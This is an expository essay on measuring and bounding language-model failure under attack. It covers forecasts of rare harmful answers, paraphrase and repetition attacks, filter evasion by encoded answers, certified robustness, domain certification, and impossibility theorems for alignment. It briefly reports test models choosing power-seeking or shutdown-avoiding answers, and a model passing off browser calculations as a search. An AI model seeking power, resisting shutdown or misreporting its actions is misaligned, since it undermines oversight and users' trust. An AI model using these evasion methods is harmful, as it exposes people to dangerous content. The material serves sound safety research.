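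Driscoll's exception may be the most important part of the argument for AI models. Safety engineers often reach very low failure probabilities by combining parts that fail independently. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives the arithmetic for a complex channel backed by a simple one. If the complex channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and the simple channel has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the product of the two probabilities is one in a million. The engineers then have to add the chance that one cause disables both channels. In British nuclear practice they may not claim less than $10^{-5}$ for this chance, so the total comes to about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, nearly all of it from the common cause.

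An attacker can be the common cause of failures in separate safeguards. Suppose a developer uses a filter to check a language model's answers. The model wrongly complies with one harmful request in 1,000, and the filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000. Multiplying these rates suggests that both fail on one harmful request in a million, which may be about right for people who ask once and give up. But an attacker keeps changing the request until one version gets past both, for instance by asking the model to write its answer in a code that the filter cannot read.

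## Counting attackers as part of the input distribution

The simplest fix is to include attackers in the existing operational profile. People who try to break a model are also users who send some share of the traffic, and the developer has logs of it. If the profile includes their inputs, a failure rate estimated from it takes attacks into account.

### Operational adversarial examples

Reliability researchers were considering how likely adversarial inputs are in use before chat assistants were common. An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from one a neural network handles correctly, but that the network gets wrong. Testers usually try to find as many of these as they can. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) object that many of them would almost never occur in use. They cite E. N. Adams's 1984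 finding that about a third of the bugs in some conventional software would have taken 5,000 years of everyday running to appear. Because testing budgets are limited, they would rather look for "operational" adversarial examples, those relatively likely to occur in use.

A companion paper, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), turns this into a calculation. It divides possible inputs into small cells, estimates how often the network fails in each, and adds up the failure rates weighted by each cell's share of use. This is the same sum, $\sum p_i q_i$, that Bishop and Povyakalo use for classes of demand. The weights made a large difference on a standard set of handwritten digits, where the plain average failure rate over the cells was 10.7% and the weighted rate was 3.7%. On a set of small colour photographs,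 the two rates were nearly equal, at 23.8% and 23.4%.

For images there are too many cells to test, so Zhao and colleagues rank them by their share of use and test the most common ones until they cover, say, 99% of use. The assessor can assume that the network always fails in the remaining cells, or that it fails there as often as in the tested ones.

An attacker who finds a cell where the network fails can raise that cell's weight to 1, as with Bishop and Povyakalo's classes. The untested cells are a good place for an attacker to look, since the assessor skipped them because ordinary users seldom reach them. In a footnote, Zhao and colleagues limit their method to natural disturbances because attackers' behaviour is hard to model as a distribution over inputs.

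Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the method and defend its use of probabilities. They argue that a network with no adversarial examples is hardly ever achievable and that every practical application has some acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that the failure probability is below that level. They tried the method on underwater and ground vehicles, where the argument is convincing because the inputs don't depend on the network's weaknesses.

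### Hostile users as a share of traffic

Attackers may be easier to model in bulk than one by one. Insurers can price burglary without knowing which houses burglars will pick. Write $O$ for the distribution of ordinary inputs, $H$ for the distribution of hostile ones, and $\varepsilon$ for the hostile share of traffic. The whole traffic then has the distribution

$$P = (1-\varepsilon)\,O + \varepsilon H,$$

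and if the model fails on a fraction $q_O$ of ordinary inputs and $q_H$ of hostile ones, its overall failure rate is

$$Q = (1-\varepsilon)\,q_O + \varepsilon\, q_H.$$

Counting attackers as part of the input distribution is mathematically sound. If one message in 1,000 is hostile, and the model fails on 5% of hostile messages and one in a million ordinary ones, the overall failure rate is about 0.005%. At a billion messages a day, that is roughly 51,000 failures, nearly all of them from attackers. Developers of a chat service can also draw test inputs from a record of what people typed, an advantage over the people who tested reactor protection software, who had to estimate how often rare plant incidents happen.

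Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with one GPT-5-series model, cut each off after a user message, and had the next model in the series write the reply. Automated graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the team ran the same graders on its real traffic and compared the rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026.

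OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its median forecast of the rate of misbehaviour was off by a factor of 1.5. When a rate rose or fell by at least that factor, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For disallowed content, it got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, so a collection of difficult prompts is evidently a poor guide to how often difficulties arise.

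Williams and colleagues also checked how much of the error came from changes in what users sent. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations from its predecessor's time instead of its own would have made no forecast wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The worst errors came from the simulation itself. One kind of misbehaviour, in which the model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search, was 21 times as common as predicted, apparently because the simulated tools didn't behave like the real ones.

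So the mix of requests seems fairly stable from one release to the next, as the mixture model requires. Nine of the 20 categories are disallowed content, such as sexual material, so the traffic presumably includes many people asking for things they shouldn't get.

The study is weaker evidence about determined attackers. It leaves out Temporary Chats, API traffic, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and a careful attacker would probably be in one of those groups. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that limit would happen nearly 5,000 times. OpenAI presents the simulation as a complement to adversarial testing, and warns that past traffic may not match how people use a more capable model.

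The weak point of the mixture is $q_H$, because it depends on what attackers have learned about this particular model. The ordinary failure rate $q_O$ behaves much like the pfd of a reactor's protection system. In the example above, if somebody posts a jailbreak that works 60% of the time and all the hostile users switch to it, the overall failure rate rises about twelvefold overnight, even though the model and the share of hostile messages haven't changed. That share may also grow if attackers who had given up come back.

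One bound survives even this. Since $q_H$ can't exceed 1,

$$Q \le (1-\varepsilon)\,q_O + \varepsilon,$$

whatever the attackers do. If at most one message in 1,000 is hostile, no amount of skill can push the overall failure rate much above 0.1%. For harms that simply add up, such as rude replies, this may be all the developer needs. But the bound depends on a cap on $\varepsilon$, and attackers can send as many messages as the service lets them. It also allows a million failures in a billion messages. When a single failure could be a disaster, the average over everybody's messages is the wrong thing to measure.

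### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the worst case directly. They use the fact that a language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request many times and then comply. The elicitation probability of a query $x$, written $p(x)$ here, is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. When a test takes only one answer per query, a refusal doesn't show whether $p(x)$ is zero or 1%.

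From the elicitation probabilities of $n$ queries, Jones and colleagues define two main measures of risk. The worst-query risk is the largest of them,

$$\max_{1 \le i \le n} p(x_i),$$

and the aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer if each query gets one answer:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - p(x_i)\bigr).$$

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can be very different. If 500,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the worst-query risk is also one in 100,000, but the aggregate risk is over 99%. A third measure, behaviour frequency, is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold.

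The difficulty is that the worst of 90,000 queries is probably much worse than anything in a test set of 1,000. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate. They first convert each elicitation probability into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the far tail of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one that belongs to the Gumbel distribution, for which

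$$S(\psi) = 1 - e^{-t}, \qquad t = e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta},$$

where $\mu$ and $\beta$ set the location and spread. Far out in the tail $t$ is tiny, so $1 - e^{-t}$ is almost equal to $t$. Taking logarithms gives a straight line,

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

with $a = -1/\beta$, which is negative, and $b = \mu/\beta$. To estimate $a$ and $b$, they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set.

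The forecast then takes a few lines of algebra. Let $\psi_n$ be the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, so that $S(\psi_n) = 1/n$. Putting this into the line gives

$$-\ln n = a\psi_n + b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

(The paper prints the second equation with the sign of $b$ reversed.) Undoing the conversion gives the matching elicitation probability $p_n$, which serves as the forecast of the worst-query risk among $n$ queries:

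$$-\ln p_n = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}.$$

Because $a$ is negative, each tenfold increase in $n$ shrinks $-\ln p_n$ by the same factor. Suppose that in a test set of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-6}$. The size of the exponent falls from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, so the line predicts 4.5 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 3.4 for the worst of 100,000, or one chance in 2,400. For the worst of a million queries, the predicted probability is one in 340, far higher than any in the test set.

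Jones and colleagues offer an intuition, but no proof, that the tail has the Gumbel shape. The intuition is based on how regularly a model's prediction error falls as its training grows. Without a proof, the case for the line depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

For their main test, they chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information. They then computed how likely each of four Anthropic models was to answer with one specific harmful sentence. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

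The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of just the tail. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead developers to think a system is safer than it is.

The average error, however, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses probably concern tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. Larger test sets improved the forecasts. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

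A fixed sentence is a crude stand-in for a harmful answer because there are many ways to word the same instructions. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled at least 100 answers per query and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the most effective query would work more than half the time.

The researchers also tested the method without an attacker. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model for work such as sales or medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each. Some of the answers involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average. The questions were synthetic, and a model may act differently when it isn't choosing between two options, but the sampling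 assumption is plausible for this kind of accident.

Jones and colleagues assume that adversaries are non-adaptive, so no query depends on the model's earlier answers. They also assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution, so only the number of queries changes. They hope that historical queries will be representative for many kinds of risk, but acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust to the model.

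In one experiment, they asked whether a tester with a fixed budget should have queries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or by the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the example they plot, Sonnet's queries had a higher worst-query risk, and that risk grew faster with the number of queries. Each fitted line describes queries from one source, so a developer who fits one to the attempts of last year's users learns little about a more skilled group.

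### Asking the same thing again

Computing elicitation probabilities by brute force is expensive. If a model answers harmfully once in 10,000 tries, a tester who samples 500 answers has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, get round this with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often, sample from that version, and correct for the difference. If $o_1, \dots, o_k$ are its answers to a query $x$, the estimate is

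$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{P(o_j \mid x)}{U(o_j \mid x)}\, h(o_j),$$

where $P$ and $U$ are the probabilities of the answer under the original and unsafe versions, and $h$ is 1 if an automated judge finds the answer harmful and 0 if not. A harmful answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give counts as only a thousandth of a failure.

The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

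Before making any estimates, Angell and colleagues checked how much they would miss by looking at only one answer per request. They gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. They first recorded one answer per request from each model with the randomness switched off, then sampled 10,000 answers to every request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
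|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many samples, errors by the judge could matter. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, false alarms alone would put about 63% of requests in the last column. But the actual judge flagged something in only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms can't explain most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B unless they are much more common for Llama's answers than for Olmo's.

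Rewording mattered even more than repetition. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The paraphrasing shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. An attacker would need millions of attempts on average if they kept repeating the original, but fewer than 90 if they cycled through the 25 paraphrases, even with no skill and without learning from the replies.

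Forecasting is still possible if the test queries include paraphrases. Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of each query in a random 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and used the results to predict the worst-query risk in the other 70%. If a share $F(\tau)$ of queries have an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. The predictions were close, but the test was easier than predicting the risk from a new kind of request. Each request had 25 versions, so nearly every request in the larger part also had a paraphrase in the smaller one.

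Much stronger models also do worse when they have to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. Some drop is inevitable. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. The exam also overstates everyday error rates, because it was built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

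*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports a similar pattern for school mathematics problems. The median model of the 21 tested failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had solved in their standard form, and solved at least one rewording of 64% of the problems it had failed. Neither study involves attackers or harmful requests, but refusals are presumably at least as sensitive to rewording as answers to mathematics problems.

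### How far the forecasts reach

A developer planning to go from 1,000 test users to 100,000 similar ones has good reason to use these methods. The simplest multiplies the number of queries by the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this formula to show that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures, but presents it as a first approximation that doesn't model adaptive or adversarial behaviour. Jones and colleagues also forecast the worst query. These methods work well for accidents, which meet the sampling assumption.

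Unskilled attempts also fit in the input distribution. Many people who want something forbidden will ask for it directly, ask again, and perhaps reword the request a few times. Developers can sample this behaviour from logs or generate it with another model, and the results of Angell and colleagues suggest that it accounts for many failures that a test with only one answer per request would miss.

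Jones and colleagues also argue for forecasts over deliberate searches for failures, because a search can find failures so rare that they would never occur in use and can miss others by looking in the wrong place. Any search can miss failures, including an attacker's. But rarity is a reason to discount a failure only if it would have to happen by accident, since an attacker can run the same search and find it.

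Skilled attackers break the sampling assumption during the conversation. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend their estimate to several turns, but this requires a simulated user, which assigns a probability to each possible next message given everything so far. A developer might learn these probabilities from logs for ordinary users. But an attacker's next message depends on what the new model has just answered, and the logs contain only the old model's answers. Williams and colleagues avoid the problem by simulating a single reply. They found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but they studied general traffic, where few people are probing for weaknesses.

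Jones and colleagues suggest running the forecasts during deployment as well, using the largest elicitation probability so far as a warning signal. The distribution would then have to stay stable for days instead of months. This could work against a population that gradually words its requests better, because the largest elicitation probability would rise gradually before it became dangerous. It would give no warning of an attacker who develops a jailbreak on a copy of an open model, where the developer has no logs, and uses it on the service only once it works.

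## Requiring safe behaviour on every input in a stated set

A forecast based on what users have sent so far fails when an attacker prepares a jailbreak out of the developer's sight. A worst-case definition needs no forecast, because the developer claims that the system behaves safely on every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has thought of yet.

### Why it no longer matters who chooses the input

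A claim about a distribution limits how often the system fails on inputs drawn from it, while a claim about a region $R$ rules out failure on every input in $R$. A system that fails on one very rare input can satisfy the first claim until somebody starts sending that input on purpose, but if that input is in $R$, the second claim was false from the start. A true claim about $R$ stays true whatever attackers send, because they can only choose inputs from $R$ and all of those are safe. The calculation therefore doesn't need the scale factor, which measures how much a changed profile weakens a bound.

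Language models need a slightly weaker version, because almost any text has some tiny probability of appearing in an answer. For some small $\varepsilon$, the claim has to be

$$\max_{x \in R}\ \Pr\,[\text{the system fails on } x] \le \varepsilon .$$

This also limits attackers who learn from earlier answers. If $x$ includes the whole conversation so far, each attempt succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ whatever came before it, so the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is at most $k\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, a million attempts have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a failure. Feedback can cut the search for a bad input from a billion guesses to 30, but only if such an input exists.

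It is hard to show that a system meets this requirement. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard, defines a domain as a set of possible inputs. According to the standard, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a network keeps its performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis. Testing every input is infeasible because a colour image of $n$ pixels can take up to $256^{3n}$ values, a number with more than 362,000 digits for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

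Proofs are easier when each input variable has a meaning of its own. In a collision-avoidance system, engineers can state the valid altitudes and speeds and try to prove a property for all of them, which the standard calls global robustness. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so it is hard to say which combinations of pixels are valid images. Researchers who work on images therefore usually prove local robustness, which covers only images close to one example.

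### Every image within a fixed distance

A classifier is robust at an image $x$ with radius $r$ if it gives the same answer for every image within distance $r$ of $x$. The distance is usually Euclidean, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 can turn one black pixel white or change 1,000 pixels by about 0.03 each.

One way to certify this is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the first tight guarantee. The method takes any classifier and wraps it in a vote. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy, classifies all the copies, and returns the most common answer. Suppose that the winning class has a probability of at least $p_A$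 under this noise and every other class has at most $p_B$. The vote then gives the same answer for every image closer than

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is about 1.16.

The proof looks for the classifier that would do worst. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $d$, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but it still overlaps the old cloud. With two classes, Cohen and colleagues show that the classifier hurt most by the move has a flat boundary at right angles to it, and that the winning class then falls to a probability of

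$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a move of 1.0 lowers it from 99% to about 63%, which still wins the vote.

The system can only estimate $p_A$ by sampling. The sampling assumption holds here because the system draws the noise itself and the attacker has no influence on it, so the statistics are as sound as they are for a reactor's protection software.

Certificates are also possible without sampling. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, build a network whose output provably cannot change faster than its input, so the margin by which a class wins determines how far the input can safely change. Earlier networks of this kind were small, but theirs has up to two billion parameters. Its certified accuracy, the share of test images that it gets right and provably keeps right within a stated distance, kept rising with size. The table gives results on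 ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Method | Distance | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |
| LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

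### Attackers who need not start from a test image

The percentages in that table are averages over test images. Each certificate accounts for the worst change to an image, but the image is drawn at random. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that the field's usual measure of robustness is an expectation over the data, "not a worst case guarantee". An attacker who can choose the starting image will choose one without a certificate, and at a distance of 1.0 smoothing leaves 63% of test images without one.

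Gilmer and colleagues objected mainly to the distance limit. It had become standard in well over 50 papers on defences, many of which justified it by saying that attackers want their changes to go unnoticed. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make imperceptible changes, and found no compelling case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Spammers create their images from scratch, and people who stream a boxing match illegally don't mind if the picture looks different from the original, as long as viewers can follow the fight.

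Distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole image by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change by any of the usual formulas.

The certificates correctly prove what they state about the set they cover, but attackers can use inputs outside that set. A flight envelope that leaves out air temperature similarly omits a condition that matters. Later researchers mostly accepted the criticism. According to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the fixed distance served as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness. It gave researchers a shared, measurable problem, which the field has still largely failed to solve. Research on language models then dropped the distance limit altogether.

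### Why text has no agreed distance

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, observe that a reader can see any alteration to a prompt, which makes it hard to say how far an attacker may go. Counting changed words doesn't set a useful limit, because deleting "not" from an instruction reverses it, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. A model's behaviour doesn't follow meaning closely either, as Angell and colleagues showed with paraphrases.

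Rando and colleagues give a more basic reason. The right label for an image depends on what the image shows. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct, so the attack only makes sense if the picture still shows a cat. Instructions for a weapon are unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so the attacker has no original meaning to preserve and no reason to stay near any particular prompt. The natural set for a worst-case claim is every prompt the system accepts. ISO/IEC's standard suggests a maximum length as one way to bound a domain of text, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are still about $10^{4699}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens.

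Some researchers think this simplifies the problem, because a developer only has to prevent certain outputs. Rando and colleagues reply that defining what the model must never write is still hard, because people can express the same knowledge in many ways. If a developer can define those outputs, though, the limit can apply to the answers and leave the prompts unrestricted.

### Domain certification

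*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Its example is a health-advice chatbot that should not help anyone commit tax fraud, however cleverly the user asks. The paper offers the closest thing so far to a worst-case domain definition for a language model, although its "domain" is a range of answer topics.

Let $L(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model answers the prompt $x$ with exactly the text $y$, and let $F$ be the set of forbidden answers. For the chatbot, $F$ contains meaningful text on other topics but can leave out harmless gibberish. The model is $\varepsilon$-domain-certified with respect to $F$ if

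$$L(y \mid x) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every } y \in F .$$

To achieve this, Emde and colleagues add a small "guide" model, which they train from scratch on text about the permitted topic. Their algorithm, VALID, works as follows:

1. The main model drafts an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$.
2. The guide model computes $G(y)$, the probability that it would write the same text. It never sees the prompt.
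3. VALID returns the draft if $L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} G(y)$, where $N$ is the length of the draft in tokens and $k$ sets how strict the test is.
4. If the draft fails the test, the main model writes another. After $T$ failed drafts, VALID declines to answer.

The bound follows almost immediately. VALID can return $y$ only if the main model writes it and it passes the test. The chance of writing it is $L(y \mid x)$, and an answer that passes has an $L(y \mid x)$ of at most $2^{kN} G(y)$. Allowing for $T$ drafts, the combined system $M$ satisfies

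$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y).$$

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side of the bound, so the bound stays the same however much the service lets an attacker influence the main model.

Suppose the main model gives every token a probability of 0.1 in two ten-token answers, one on topic and one off topic. The guide gives each token 0.05 in the on-topic answer and 0.01 in the off-topic one. (Emde and colleagues use the same per-token figures to explain why their test allows for length.) Let $k = 2$ and $T = 1$, so the main model may give an answer up to four times as much probability per token as the guide does.

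| | On-topic answer | Off-topic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, $L(y \mid x)$ | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-10}$ |
| Guide model, $G(y)$ | about $10^{-13}$ | $10^{-20}$ |
| Limit, $4^{10}\, G(y)$ | about $10^{-7}$ | about $10^{-14}$ |
| Outcome | VALID returns it | VALID rejects it |

Now suppose an attacker finds a prompt that makes the main model certain to write the off-topic answer. The answer's probability is then 1, far above the limit of $10^{-14}$, so VALID rejects it every time. The answer can pass only if the main model gives it a probability of $10^{-14}$ or less, and then the model will almost never write it.

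Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three narrow topics: Shakespeare's plays, news about computer science, and medical questions. The medical system used Llama-3-8B as its main model and a guide with 184 million parameters, trained on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. They set $k$ so that VALID wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic answers. At that setting, for each topic, 95% of the off-topic test answers had a certified probability below $10^{-10}$ under any prompt.

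With stricter certificates, VALID rejects more correct answers. The uncertified medical model scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research. When Emde and colleagues counted a question as correct only if VALID also accepted the right answer written out in full, the score fell to 66.7% with $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and to 47.7% with $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$.

In their example, a service handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year, which requires an $\varepsilon$ of around $10^{-9}$. That would lower the score on the medical benchmark by 7 to 26 percentage points, and probably by closer to 26.

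### What the certificate does not cover

The calculation for that service works if there is only one forbidden answer. The certificate limits each answer separately, so with 1,000 forbidden answers it allows up to 1,000 times as many incidents. Adding up the bound over all forbidden answers of $N$ tokens gives

$$\Pr\,[M \text{ gives some forbidden answer of } N \text{ tokens}] \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(F_N),$$

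where $G(F_N)$ is the guide's total probability of writing one. With $k = 2$ the multiplier is about a million for ten tokens and about $10^{60}$ for 100. Emde and colleagues say that the sum is intractable in practice, because there are exponentially many forbidden answers and nobody can describe the set precisely. That is why they bound the worst single answer instead.

Nobody can list every forbidden answer, so the system is certified on a finite sample of them. For the medical system, the sample comes from a general question-answering data set with the medical categories removed. The guarantee covers every prompt, but only the answers in the sample. The bound may be much weaker for an answer outside the sample, and an attacker may want one of those. The developer could compute the bound for that answer too, but would first have to think of it. The method still relies on a sampling assumption,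 but about outputs rather than inputs, which weakens the guarantee less.

The method also doesn't block harmful answers that are on topic. A small guide trained on medical text will probably assign similar probabilities to "take two tablets" and "take twenty tablets". Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the guide often can't distinguish sentences that look similar but have opposite meanings, and describe their method as "shushing" a model more than aligning it. Since the guide doesn't take the question as input, it can also approve an answer that is on topic only when read without the question. For example, it could let a tax chatbot answer "once a year", which is sensible for tax returns, when the user had asked how often to shower.

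All of this depends on the topic being narrow. The guide rejects text about tax fraud because its training data contained nothing similar. For a general-purpose assistant, developers would have to train the guide on everything the assistant may discuss, including chemistry, medicine and computer security. A dangerous answer on one of these subjects would then look much like a permitted one.

### Whether a general-purpose model could meet such a claim

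Several theorists have argued that a general-purpose model cannot meet a worst-case claim by training alone. The best-known result comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one,

$$L = \alpha L_- + (1-\alpha) L_+ ,$$

and score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. Their theorem needs three assumptions:

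1. The bad component has some weight, $\alpha > 0$, however small.
2. Its average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt.
3. It is distinguishable from the good component. In text that $L_-$ writes, each new sentence is more probable under $L_-$ than under $L_+$, by more than $\beta$ on average when measured as a difference in log-probability.

Then for any $\delta > 0$ there is a prompt of

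$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \delta$.

In the proof, the prompt is evidence about which component is generating the text. Each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies that component's odds by roughly $e^{\beta}$. Training can make the bad component's initial weight $\alpha$ very small, but the prompt length needed to offset this grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$.

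Wolf and colleagues estimated $\ln(1/\alpha)$ at between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ at between 5 and 20 for two behaviours, agreeableness and hostility to immigration, in models from the Llama family. With $\delta = 0.1$, the formula gives between one and seven sentences. When $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is 30, the bad component starts with a weight of about one in ten trillion. If training made that weight 1,000 times smaller, the result would increase by fewer than two sentences.

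The estimated $\beta$ was about five times larger for a model with safety training than for one without it. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, which shortens the prompt needed to bring it out.

*Mission Impossible* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Su and colleagues split a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous subject, and a query, the way of asking about it. The attacker may change only the query. They assume that safety training leaves the harmful answers about a concept possible, and that changing the query can shift the model's probabilities over answers by up to some distance $\Delta$. The attacker then finds a jailbreak with a probability of at least

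$$1 - c\left(1 - \Phi\left(a + \Delta\sqrt{n-1}\right)\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of possible answers, and $a$ rises with the number of harmful answers. The factor $c$ measures how far training has concentrated the model in a region so safe that a shift of $\Delta$ cannot move the model out of it. The probability is over the models that training might have produced.

If the $\Phi$ term is 0.999 and $c$ is 10, the attacker succeeds with a probability of at least 99%. If $c$ is 1,000, the formula gives zero and the theorem no longer rules anything out. Su and colleagues expect the safe region to be small in practice, because there are many ways to word a harmful answer and developers can write only a limited number of safe ones. But the theorem assumes that attackers can move the model by $\Delta$, and developers would largely want to know how far attackers can move it.

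Su and colleagues also used their analysis to improve training. The usual method penalises a model for drifting from its earlier version, which helps preserve harmful answers as well as useful ones. They changed the penalty for harmful prompts, and the average success rate of attacks fell from 42% to 37% on one benchmark and from 28% to 21% on another. This supports their diagnosis, but the model is still far from a worst-case guarantee.

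Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, that for some language models no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They conclude that developers can't achieve safety with filters that have no access to the model's internals. The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that any particular commercial model is one of them.

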